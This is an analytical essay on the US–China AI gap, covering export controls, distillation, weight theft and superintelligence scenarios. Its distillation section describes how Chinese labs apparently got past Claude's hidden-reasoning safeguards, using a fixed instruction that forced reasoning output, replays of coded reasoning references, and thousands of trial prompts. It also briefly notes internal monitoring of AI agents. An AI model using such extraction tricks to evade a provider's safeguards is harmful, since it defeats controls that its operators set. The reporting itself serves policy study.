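Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build a chip industry that will eventually make the controls useless. Before 2023, Chinese companies had little reason to buy Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's were better, easier to program and readily available. The US restrictions on Nvidia gave Huawei customers, which a chipmaker needs to pay for its next generation and to find the faults that only appear in heavy use.

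There is considerable evidence for this. Chinese chips have taken about two-fifths of a market that Nvidia dominated before 2023. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been adapting their systems to Huawei's Ascend chips. Because of the November rule, Moonshot, which had preferred to rent Nvidia chips, now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs, according to the Reuters report. Chan expects the rule to widen the performance gap in the near term while making Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. He thinks the real test will be how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform.

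Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national semiconductor fund in 2014, and its attitude to the H20 and H200 suggests it would protect Huawei's market even if the United States allowed every sale. On this view, loosening the controls would give Chinese developers better chips without making Beijing less determined to replace them.

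Market share is also a poor measure of progress. Huawei can gain share because Nvidia has to leave the Chinese market, even while China's total supply of computing power grows more slowly than it otherwise would. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall further behind Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

The two sides are often talking about different controls. Restrictions on chips increase demand for Chinese chips, while restrictions on tools and memory reduce China's ability to make them. Extra demand does little for Huawei while it lacks the memory and working dies to meet existing demand. The self-reliance argument is therefore strongest against a policy that blocks chips but allows equipment sales. ASML's sales suggest that the United States has partly followed such a policy.

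Software may be the exception. Better programming tools for Huawei's chips depend more on engineers and users than on advanced machines, and the controls give Huawei more users. Some of that work would survive even if the controls ended. For the next two or three years, the lost computing power very likely hurts China more than the extra learning helps. Over ten years or more, that could reverse, and then much depends on when superintelligence arrives.

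### How many months the controls add

Since the dates of the rules can't reveal the effect, the best alternative is to ask how much computing power the controls take away and how long developers normally need to gain that much. If computing power grows at a steady rate:

months lost = 12 × ln(compute without controls ÷ compute with controls) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The AI Futures Project estimated that controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies in 2025. Without controls, the same budget would have bought 1.6 times as much compute. The world's AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year, so it takes 4.7 months to grow 1.6-fold.

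This probably overstates the delay, because models also improve through better methods, which Chinese developers can use despite having fewer chips. If better methods triple what developers get from the same compute each year, which is a fairly conventional assumption, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the same shortfall causes a delay of 2.4 months.

The formula also gives rough values for the H200 offer and the November rule. Both start from ChinaTalk's estimate that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about a million of which it rents abroad.

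| Change | Ratio of compute | Months, counting compute alone | Months, counting better methods too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls raise prices by 60% (2025) | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| All 880,000 approved chips reach China | 1.3 | 2.7 (gained) | 1.4 (gained) |
| China loses every chip it rents abroad | 1.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 |

The export controls in force in 2025 plausibly account for two to five months of Chinese models' lag of about seven months. American companies would still have been ahead without the controls, since they spent four times as much on chips.

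The November rule could add another two to four months, probably from late 2027, once models planned under the old rules have been released. That estimate assumes a complete cut-off. The delay will be shorter if BIS grants licences, smugglers replace some of the lost chips, or developers move their less demanding work to Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

The estimate of two to five months could be wrong in either direction, and a true figure of one month or eight wouldn't be shocking. The estimate assumes that Chinese companies would have had the same budgets without controls. If they would have spent more with good chips easy to get, the controls delayed them more than the table suggests. The delay could also be smaller, because China splits its computing power among many developers and some of the extra chips would have gone into duplicate work. Beijing's restrictions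 on purchases are another reason to think so, as is copying, which lets a follower reach a given ability with less compute than the leader needed.

The formula treats every developer as always turning computing power into ability at the same rate. That simplification was roughly acceptable while human researchers in both countries did most of the work. If AI systems take over much of that research, a developer with more chips can run more of these systems, and the same chip shortage could set China back by far more than these few months.

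## Copying: how much a follower gains from the leader's models and methods

Chinese developers trail American ones by months, although China has about a seventh of America's computing power. One reason is that a follower needs less compute than the leader did to reach the same ability. It can read the leader's published research, hire people who know the unpublished research, train on the leader's outputs and wait for chips and methods to improve. During 2026, American companies and agencies accused most of the leading Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs without permission, but nobody has shown how many months such training saves.

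### Why following is cheaper

The leader has to run experiments to find out what works, and these took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A follower can skip some of them by looking at the leader's products. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1-preview, but anyone could see that training a model to reason at length improved its results. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

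Published research helps a follower less than it used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing similar about GPT-4 in 2023. They think new methods now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change companies and rivals who have the same idea independently.

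A follower also gains by waiting, because each year a dollar buys more compute and a given amount of compute produces more ability. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues divide the benefit into two effects, following *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same argument about data. The access effect is that a given ability costs less to reach, and the performance effect is that a given budget reaches a higher ability. Followers notice mainly the access effect, while the leader gets the performance effect.

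Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on each model, the follower spends $100 million, and the cost of any given ability falls to a third each year:

| Years from now | Cost of the leader's present ability | What the follower's budget buys, at today's prices | What the leader's budget buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $300 million | $3 billion |
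| 2 | $111 million | $900 million | $9 billion |
| 3 | $37 million | $2.7 billion | $27 billion |

Just after the second year, the follower can afford what the leader has now. By then the leader is ten times further on, so the follower never gets any closer:

lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

With these numbers, the lag stays constant at 2.1 years. Cheaper training therefore ensures that a follower eventually reaches each level the leader has reached, but it doesn't close the gap. Leaders have also raised their budgets faster than others, which lengthens the lag.

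One exception is when extra ability stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then everyone else has been able to catch up. AI research or cyberattacks may also have a point beyond which extra ability doesn't help, but if so, nobody knows where it is.

### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model first collects tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to that model, the "teacher". It saves the answers, throws out the wrong or badly written ones, and uses the rest to fine-tune its own model, the "student". Training works through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

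loss = −sum of ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's next token)

The student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The developer can also have the teacher grade the student's work or write new exercises for reinforcement learning.

All of this happens in post-training, so the follower still has to pre-train a good base model with its own chips. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an American industry body, says that the student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and how much compute the developer has for training.

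The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers. A developer without a teacher model has to find good reasoning by trial and error. If its own model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, the developer must generate about 100 attempts to get one good example. A teacher that succeeds half the time produces one in about two attempts, using its owner's chips. Distillation is thus partly a hidden transfer of compute, which export controls make scarce.

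American companies therefore hide or summarise the traces, and the copiers look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to its requests that made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer. Moonshot used the coded references that Claude returns in place of its raw reasoning, which let Anthropic's servers look the reasoning up when a conversation continues. It saved these references, started new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another developer tried more than 12,000 requests with different tricks, nearly all of which failed, and then used the successful ones on a large scale.

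### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*.

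The September count was far higher. Anthropic's figures for five companies add up to about 190 million exchanges, which Reuters rounded to "nearly 200 million":

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main uses, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Reasoning traces for training Qwen, help with AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Answering Kimi's customers, reasoning traces |
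| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Answering DeepSeek's customers, reasoning traces |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Cleaning traces it had already collected, grading |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replaying its users' sessions to create training data |

The total doesn't show how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as their own models' work, and that Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but that doesn't establish how many. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant. The companies' figures also cover different periods, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times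 Moonshot's.

The increase since February also doesn't prove that distillation grew tenfold. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba was responsible for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. The count of 151 million covers an overlapping period, so Alibaba may have sent far more requests in July, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier ones to it.

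OpenAI's narrower account, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract hidden reasoning that began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI later found similar prompts from over 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* OpenAI linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot, but could not tell whether all the users belonged to one group. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Business Today raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to train Kimi K3, but this campaign is an unlikely source because Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the peak.

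The White House had already accused Moonshot in July of using Claude's outputs to improve Kimi K3 (Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026)). Moonshot denied that distillation explained the model's performance and told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both could be partly right, because a better architecture mostly makes pre-training more efficient, while distillation improves post-training, and a strong model needs both stages to go well.

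On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also criticized DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

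According to MeriTalk, the advisory puts the amount taken at billions of tokens. Pre-training a frontier model takes trillions, so "core" can't mean that Chinese models are trained mostly on output from American models. A few billion well-chosen tokens could still matter a great deal in post-training.

The advisory makes it hard to dismiss the accusations as a commercial complaint, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the records that would let outsiders check who sent the requests. Chinese developers have very likely carried out large-scale distillation, but it is much less certain how much this improved any particular model.

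### How many months copying is worth

In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said that America led by six to nine months and could have led by 12 to 18 without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). Those ranges imply that distillation shortened the lead by three to 12 months. Chhabra offered no calculation, and his employer competes with the companies he was accusing.

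DeepSeek's compute allows a rough estimate of how much it gains from distillation. It had about a ninth of OpenAI's compute in late 2025. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the formula for the lag predicts that DeepSeek should be about 11 months behind. Its models have trailed by about eight, and distillation and anything else DeepSeek does unusually well might explain the three-month difference. But OpenAI used half its chips to serve customers. If DeepSeek used nearly all of its own for research, it had almost a quarter of OpenAI's research compute and should have been just under eight months behind, which would leave nothing for distillation to explain. This estimate therefore depends on how DeepSeek divides its chips, which outsiders don't know.

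The average lag also did not shrink in 2026, the year Anthropic recorded the most distillation. This is evidence against distillation having a very large effect, unless a worsening chip shortage cancelled out the benefit.

The new defences may provide a better test. Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its safeguards had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If distillation saves Chinese labs many months, their progress should slow noticeably in 2027, and unnamed sources already blame such defences for part of the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. But the labs can switch to distilling other companies' models, which would make the test less clear. The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models, a claim neither they nor OpenAI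 had confirmed. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had also begun distilling models from Google and Meta (The Business Times).

The benefit of copying, whatever its size, can't simply be added to the two to five months by which export controls may delay China, because the two effects depend on each other. Anthropic argues that distillation undermines the controls but needs advanced chips to work at scale. Without the outputs of American models, Chinese developers would have to generate more training data themselves, and the chip shortage would then delay them more.

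### Stolen weights and research secrets

A thief who copied a model's weights would have the model itself without having to train it. OpenAI says the July campaign involved no breach of its systems, and the other accusations described here also concern outputs, not stolen weights. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors and governments may try to break in and steal weights.

Stealing a model's weights would cut the follower's lag on that model to almost nothing. The follower could read the model's hidden reasoning, remove its safeguards and distil from it without limit. But the follower would still need chips to run the model for many users, and it might not know how to build the next one. If it couldn't improve on the stolen model, its lag would be back to seven months after seven months.

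Research secrets could be worth more over time. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that makes training three times as efficient is worth nearly six months of progress, which is more than the likely effect of the export controls in 2025. Secrets are also harder to guard than model weights, because an employee can carry a good idea out in their head. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so a company can watch for transfers of that size.

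Little is publicly known about how well the companies protect their models and methods. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes wider monitoring of AI agents inside the company and new controls to stop employees from accidentally running them with weaker protections. Anthropic introduced these measures because of its own models' behaviour, but security against spies would restrict researchers in similar ways.

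If tighter security slowed an American company's research by 10%, the company would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. The measures would make up for that if they prevented the loss of one secret worth six months of progress every five years. Excluding foreign researchers could do much more harm, because many of China's best researchers work in the United States, and those who went home would take their knowledge with them.

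### What a follower cannot copy

Distillation shortens a follower's lag but can't by itself produce a lead, because it needs a teacher model. A student model can beat its teacher at some tasks, especially if it learns from several teachers and then improves through reinforcement learning. But to gain an ability that no available model has, the follower must do the research itself.

The leader can exploit this by keeping its best models private. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Safeguards on a public model can help too. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains that suspected distillation requests to Claude Fable 5 go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to extract Fable's cyberattack skills, then gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model because it judged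 their safeguards weaker.

A company's defences against copying achieve little if a rival sells an equally good model with poor defences. Stricter defences also affect innocent customers. The three agencies suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them, but The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never know.

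Keeping a model private stops copying more reliably, but the company gives up revenue that would have paid for more chips. It loses less if the model's main value is in doing AI research for its owner. American companies would then have a stronger reason to keep their best models private, just as those models began to speed up the companies' progress.

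## Scenarios and models: whether the lag closes before superintelligence

In most published scenarios where superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, an American company builds it first, with China a few months to two years behind. If it arrives in the 2030s, forecasters disagree about who will lead, mainly because they disagree about Chinese chipmaking. The scenarios help show which assumptions lead to which lag, and by late 2026 events had tested some of those assumptions.

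### AI 2027 and the pooled Chinese project

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's contributors, summarizes it. In 2027, AI agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. That research produces AIs that are even better at research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. China steals the weights of the leading American model and stays close behind, and the two countries enter an arms race.

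Many readers thought the scenario underrated China. *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's reply, argues that the outcome depends on how much compute a single project can gather. In the scenario, China starts merging its AI efforts in 2026 and soon has two-thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, in one national project. American compute stays divided among companies, and the leading one has 15% to 20% of the world's total. So although the US has five times as much compute as China, its leading project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's. The AI Futures Project therefore expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028.

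The formula used earlier to convert compute lost to export controls into months gives a similar answer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a compute ratio between 1.5 and 2 corresponds to a lag of two to four months. If we count only chips, which grow 3.3-fold a year, the lag is four to seven months. The full fivefold ratio would mean a lag of eight to 16 months, so the forecast depends heavily on China pooling its chips.

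The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China. It assumes that America keeps enforcing its chip controls badly, and that China quickly centralises almost all its compute while America hardly centralises. Relaxing any of these assumptions would widen the American lead. The assumed date, however, favours America, because China has no time to build its own chip industry before 2028.

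### How those assumptions look in late 2026

China has shown no public sign of pooling its chips, and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai still train separate models. By ChinaTalk's April count, China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If Beijing ordered a merger that pooled two-thirds of them, the fraction AI 2027 assumes, the pool would hold 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI was using in December 2025. Without the chips that China rents abroad, the pool would shrink to 1.2 million, about as many as Anthropic was using. A real merger would probably deliver less, because different makes of chip are hard to combine in one training run and many of the chips are busy serving customers.

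Beijing may also not want such a project. Chan told Congress that China's national programmes aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations tied to the United States. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan of a stronger push towards human-level AI.

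Without pooling, the compute gap between the leading developers is much wider than in the scenario. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting rented chips. (The sevenfold ratio given earlier compares whole countries.) Based on how ability has risen with compute, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The actual lag is six to seven months, and IFP thinks distillation accounts for the difference.

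The AI Futures Project was therefore nearly right about the lag, but for a different reason. Copying seems to have helped China about as much as the project expected pooling to help.

IFP had little evidence on the effect of distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's outputs. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is larger than IFP's estimate of 6.5 months, because a follower can wait until the specialised data and training exercises that American companies bought at a premium are on sale for much less. But ChinaTalk thinks published estimates of the lag are about two months too short, because American companies keep their best models private for longer than Chinese companies do.

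The assumption of weak enforcement is now also in doubt. The November 2026 rule restricts rented chips, and the bills before Congress would go further. The AI Futures Project argued that with weak enforcement, a slight American lead in 2027 would shrink to almost nothing by 2030, while strong enforcement could preserve a large lead until 2035 or later. It estimated that strong enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars, at a time when BIS's whole budget was about $200 million.

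The forecast date of superintelligence has moved more than anything else. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model whose central estimates were May 2031 for AI that programs almost without human help and July 2034 for superintelligence. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the Japanese journalist 一色 attributes the later dates to the model's more detailed treatment of physical limits, such as shortages of chips and electricity and slow construction of data centres. Those estimates are a year old, and AI progressed quickly in 2026. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in his widely read newsletter (*AI #195*) that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued.

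### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes two possible outcomes. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When American companies release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China also puts them to use faster than America does and sells cheap AI systems to much of the world.

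The two scenarios differ in US policy. In the first, the US government stops chip smuggling, restricts the renting of chips abroad and closes gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools. It also punishes distillation and helps companies prevent it. Anthropic also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, but that affects market share more than the lag.

Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it would benefit commercially from these policies. It also gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. IFP's figures allow a rough check:

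lag in 2028 = present lag + months lost without distillation + months lost without rented chips

The present lag is six to seven months. Ending distillation would add 6.5 months and ending the use of rented chips two to four, for a total of about 15 to 18 months. That is well inside Anthropic's range, but it requires the government and the companies to stop both practices completely. Removing half of each benefit would give a lag of 10 to 12 months. IFP also favours export controls, so its agreement with Anthropic is not strong independent support.

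The second version looks much like 2026, with a lag only slightly shorter than the present one. Since May, the US government has adopted the rule on rented chips, and American companies have introduced stronger defences against distillation. Both steps make the first version more likely than it was when Anthropic wrote the paper, although the rule is new and copiers may get around the defences.

Neither version has China's chip industry catching up despite the controls, because Anthropic sees little evidence that it will. The omission is reasonable for 2028, given the forecasts of Huawei's output. The paper also assumes that AI will be transformative by then, which some supporters of looser controls dispute.

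### The case for looser controls

In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman asked whether AI would accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. They argued that if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing for it, America should tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepted that the right policy depends on this question, but expected AI to level off.

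The argument is that being first brings no permanent advantage if AI levels off. Strict controls would then make American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese chipmakers. Brookings added that the controls weren't working well, since DeepSeek and Alibaba had built popular models despite them and Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips.

Brookings wrote on 26 February 2026 that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall". Progress has continued since then. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, and the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at about 14 points a year. But Brookings' argument still holds for a case in which progress does stop. Chinese developers could then reach the same level within a year or so, even with worse chips, and export controls would only delay them.

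But "not imminent" could mean two things. AI might level off far below superintelligence, in which case Brookings is largely right. Or it might improve steadily and reach superintelligence in, say, 2035. The chips America sells in 2026 would be obsolete by then, but the chipmaking tools China buys now would still affect how many chips it could make. A late date therefore weakens the case for blocking chip sales and strengthens the case for blocking sales of chipmaking tools.

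### What changes when AI does the research

The estimates so far assume that a given amount of compute always produces the same progress. This could stop being true if AI does AI research, because the country with the better AI would also have better researchers.

AI has begun to help develop AI in both countries. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites Anthropic's own index, in which Claude led 26% of the company's measured research and development on models in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the tasks and supervised the work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model helped to train itself.

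Better AI researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems also get harder. Suppose that every time AI doubles in ability, the amount of research it can do doubles too:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × growth in difficulty ÷ 2

If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, and the first takes six months, the second takes 4.5 months and the third 3.4, so progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much research, the second takes nine months and the third 13.5, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

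In the accelerating case, the gap widens even if China's lag in months doesn't grow. A follower that stays exactly seven months behind on the same path is just under one doubling behind at the start, when the latest doubling has taken eight months. Eighteen months later, it is more than two and a half doublings behind. In the slowing case, the gap steadily shrinks even if the lag stays the same.

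The evidence doesn't settle which case is more realistic. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but considers it less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI's abilities. Benaich gives the example of autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments overnight on a single chip and keeps the changes that work. That automates a useful part of AI research, but Benaich says nobody has yet demonstrated sustained self-improvement without people.

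A shortage of compute may stop the loop. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and the supply of chips would not grow as fast as the number of researchers. The AI Futures Project modelled a case in which AI increases the pool of researchers a thousandfold, with each one as good as the best humans, and found that research would be only 25 times as fast. The project also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company values additional chips more than additional people.

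The AI Futures Project uses this result to argue that even two to four times as many talented people would barely help China, but its own numbers don't quite support that. A speed-up of 25 from a thousandfold increase is slightly less than the square root of the increase. If the same relation held for small increases, four times the talent would make research almost twice as fast. A stronger argument is that China doesn't have such an advantage. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek also had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

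A compute bottleneck would slow research in both countries, but it would slow the country with fewer chips more, because that country could run fewer AI researchers and give each one fewer experiments. For this reason, Anthropic expects a lead in compute to grow into a lead in methods. Epoch AI also thinks automated research could widen the gap, even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. In April, however, it described the gains from it so far as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing.

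The leader gets this advantage only if it keeps its automated AI researcher to itself. If American companies sell such a system to everyone, Chinese developers will speed up almost as soon as American ones do, though they will have fewer chips for testing the ideas it produces. Alibaba has already used Claude for help with AI research, according to Anthropic.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that the leading country needs 12 months to get from automated AI research to superintelligence. The follower automates its research seven months after the leader does and has a third of the leader's compute. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, and neither country copies from the other.

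The follower works at √(1/3), or 58%, of the leader's speed. It needs 12 ÷ 0.58, or about 21, months for the same work. Since it starts in month 7, it arrives in month 28, about 16 months after the leader:

lag at the end = starting lag + leader's time × (1 ÷ √(compute ratio) − 1)

= 7 + 12 × (1.73 − 1) ≈ 16 months

When the leader reaches superintelligence, the follower has completed less than a quarter of the path. Small changes to the story alter the result a great deal:

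| Change to the example | Leader arrives in month | Follower arrives in month | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 28 | 16 |
| Copying triples the follower's effective compute | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| The follower steals the leader's weights in month 6 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| The leader pauses for six months | 18 | 28 | 10 |
| The leader gives up half its compute | 17 | 28 | 11 |
| Speed rises in proportion to compute | 12 | 43 | 31 |

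The threefold benefit from copying is plausible. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Its examples include Olmo 3, which was trained partly through distillation and beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Copying on that scale would stop the lag from growing but wouldn't remove the original seven months.

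Theft is more powerful, and it helps more the later it happens. If the follower stole the weights in month 11, it would arrive less than a month after the leader. That assumes it could run the stolen model and knew how to improve it, which is uncertain. AI 2027 relies on theft to keep China near parity.

A plateau would erase the lead. Suppose neither country can get past the halfway point, which the leader reaches in month 6 and the follower in month 17. From month 17 on, the gap in ability is zero, however many more chips the leader has.

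In this example, the leader starts seven months ahead but could pause for almost 16 months and still arrive first, because the follower is slower. That is longer than the limit described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. The leader loses the extra time if the follower steals its model or obtains many more chips during the pause.

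ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Because each improvement in AI needs several times as much compute as the one before, American companies could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. Delaying the release of finished models might lose them no ground. If copying American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies delay releases by another six months, Chinese developers lose about six months of newer models to learn from.

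The most doubtful assumption is that speed scales with the square root of compute. A follower with a third of the compute has a third as many AI researchers and runs a third as many experiments, so its speed might fall by two-thirds. The lag would then reach 31 months, as the last row shows. In that time, though, the follower could buy more chips, and the leader's methods would probably leak.

The speed of the leader's progress matters too. If the leader needed only three months to reach superintelligence, the follower would arrive nine months later rather than 16. But the leader would finish four months before the follower had automated its research, so the difference in power during the lag would be far greater.

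### Published forecasts of the gap

Few people have published testable forecasts of the gap. In April 2026, Epoch AI predicted that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production. That forecast has held up so far, though Epoch was less sure about the longer run.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) took the opposite view, that leads in AI erode quickly because ideas spread. It noted that the American lead on one comparison fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though America had about ten times the compute. The lag did shrink during that period but then stopped shrinking, which suggests that the spread of ideas can keep a follower close without bringing it level.

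The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* explains its prediction that a Chinese developer would overtake American ones on a major ranking, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index. In October 2026, when the prediction was due for grading, Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google led Arena, according to Benaich. Chinese models had come first in narrower categories, but the State of AI Report had said those would not count.

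Other forecasts estimate when a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that a co-founder of Z.ai promised one before the end of 2026, while the think tank IAPS expected it in February 2027. Mythos launched in April 2026, so those dates imply lags of less than nine months and about ten months. The usual lag is six or seven months, and these may be longer because Mythos was an unusually large advance. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still described a Chinese equivalent as months away.

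In early April, before Z.ai promised a rival to Mythos, Epoch AI quoted the company's founder, Tang Jie, as saying that the gap might be widening. The two statements are compatible because China can reach Mythos's level on schedule while American companies move further ahead.

### How the arrival date changes the answer

The same lag of six or seven months can lead to different futures, depending on how much time China has to build a chip industry:

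| Superintelligence arrives | What matters most | Most plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Existing chips, copying, theft | Near-parity, or a growing lag if AI takes over research |
| Early 2030s | Chinese chip production, enforcement of controls, American electricity | Near-parity, with convergence or a growing lag both possible |
| Mid-2030s or later | Whether China can make advanced chips without foreign tools | Convergence if it can, a growing lag if it can't |

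China has few ways to catch up before 2029, since neither Huawei's chip output nor distillation is likely to close the gap by then. Stolen weights, a very long American pause or a plateau in AI progress could still let China catch up. A sudden Chinese breakthrough in methods could also close the gap, but Epoch AI sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find such breakthroughs faster. Reasoning models and most other major advances came from the companies with the most compute.

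The early 2030s are much harder to predict. If enforcement stays weak, China may have enough of its own chips by then for its electricity to matter. The AI Futures Project thinks strong controls on tools and components could delay China's independence in chips until the late 2030s.

Whether a later date for superintelligence favours China depends on its access to chipmaking tools. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan presents a projection by his new think tank that ending sales of these tools to China now could leave it making roughly 100 times fewer AI chips than America in the mid-2030s. The main targets are the deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that SMIC depends on. Khan helped to design the existing controls, and a projection so far ahead can't account for everything Chinese engineers might invent. But even if it overstates the gap by a factor of ten, China would still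 make ten times fewer AI chips than America.

In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project conceded that China would be in a strong position if the rapid acceleration of AI research didn't begin until the 2030s. Eight months after publishing *AI 2027*, the project gave 2031 as its central estimate for automated programming. By the project's own reasoning, the essay then described only the earlier part of the range of possible dates, and the outcome in the later part depended on whether America and its allies stopped selling China chipmaking machines.

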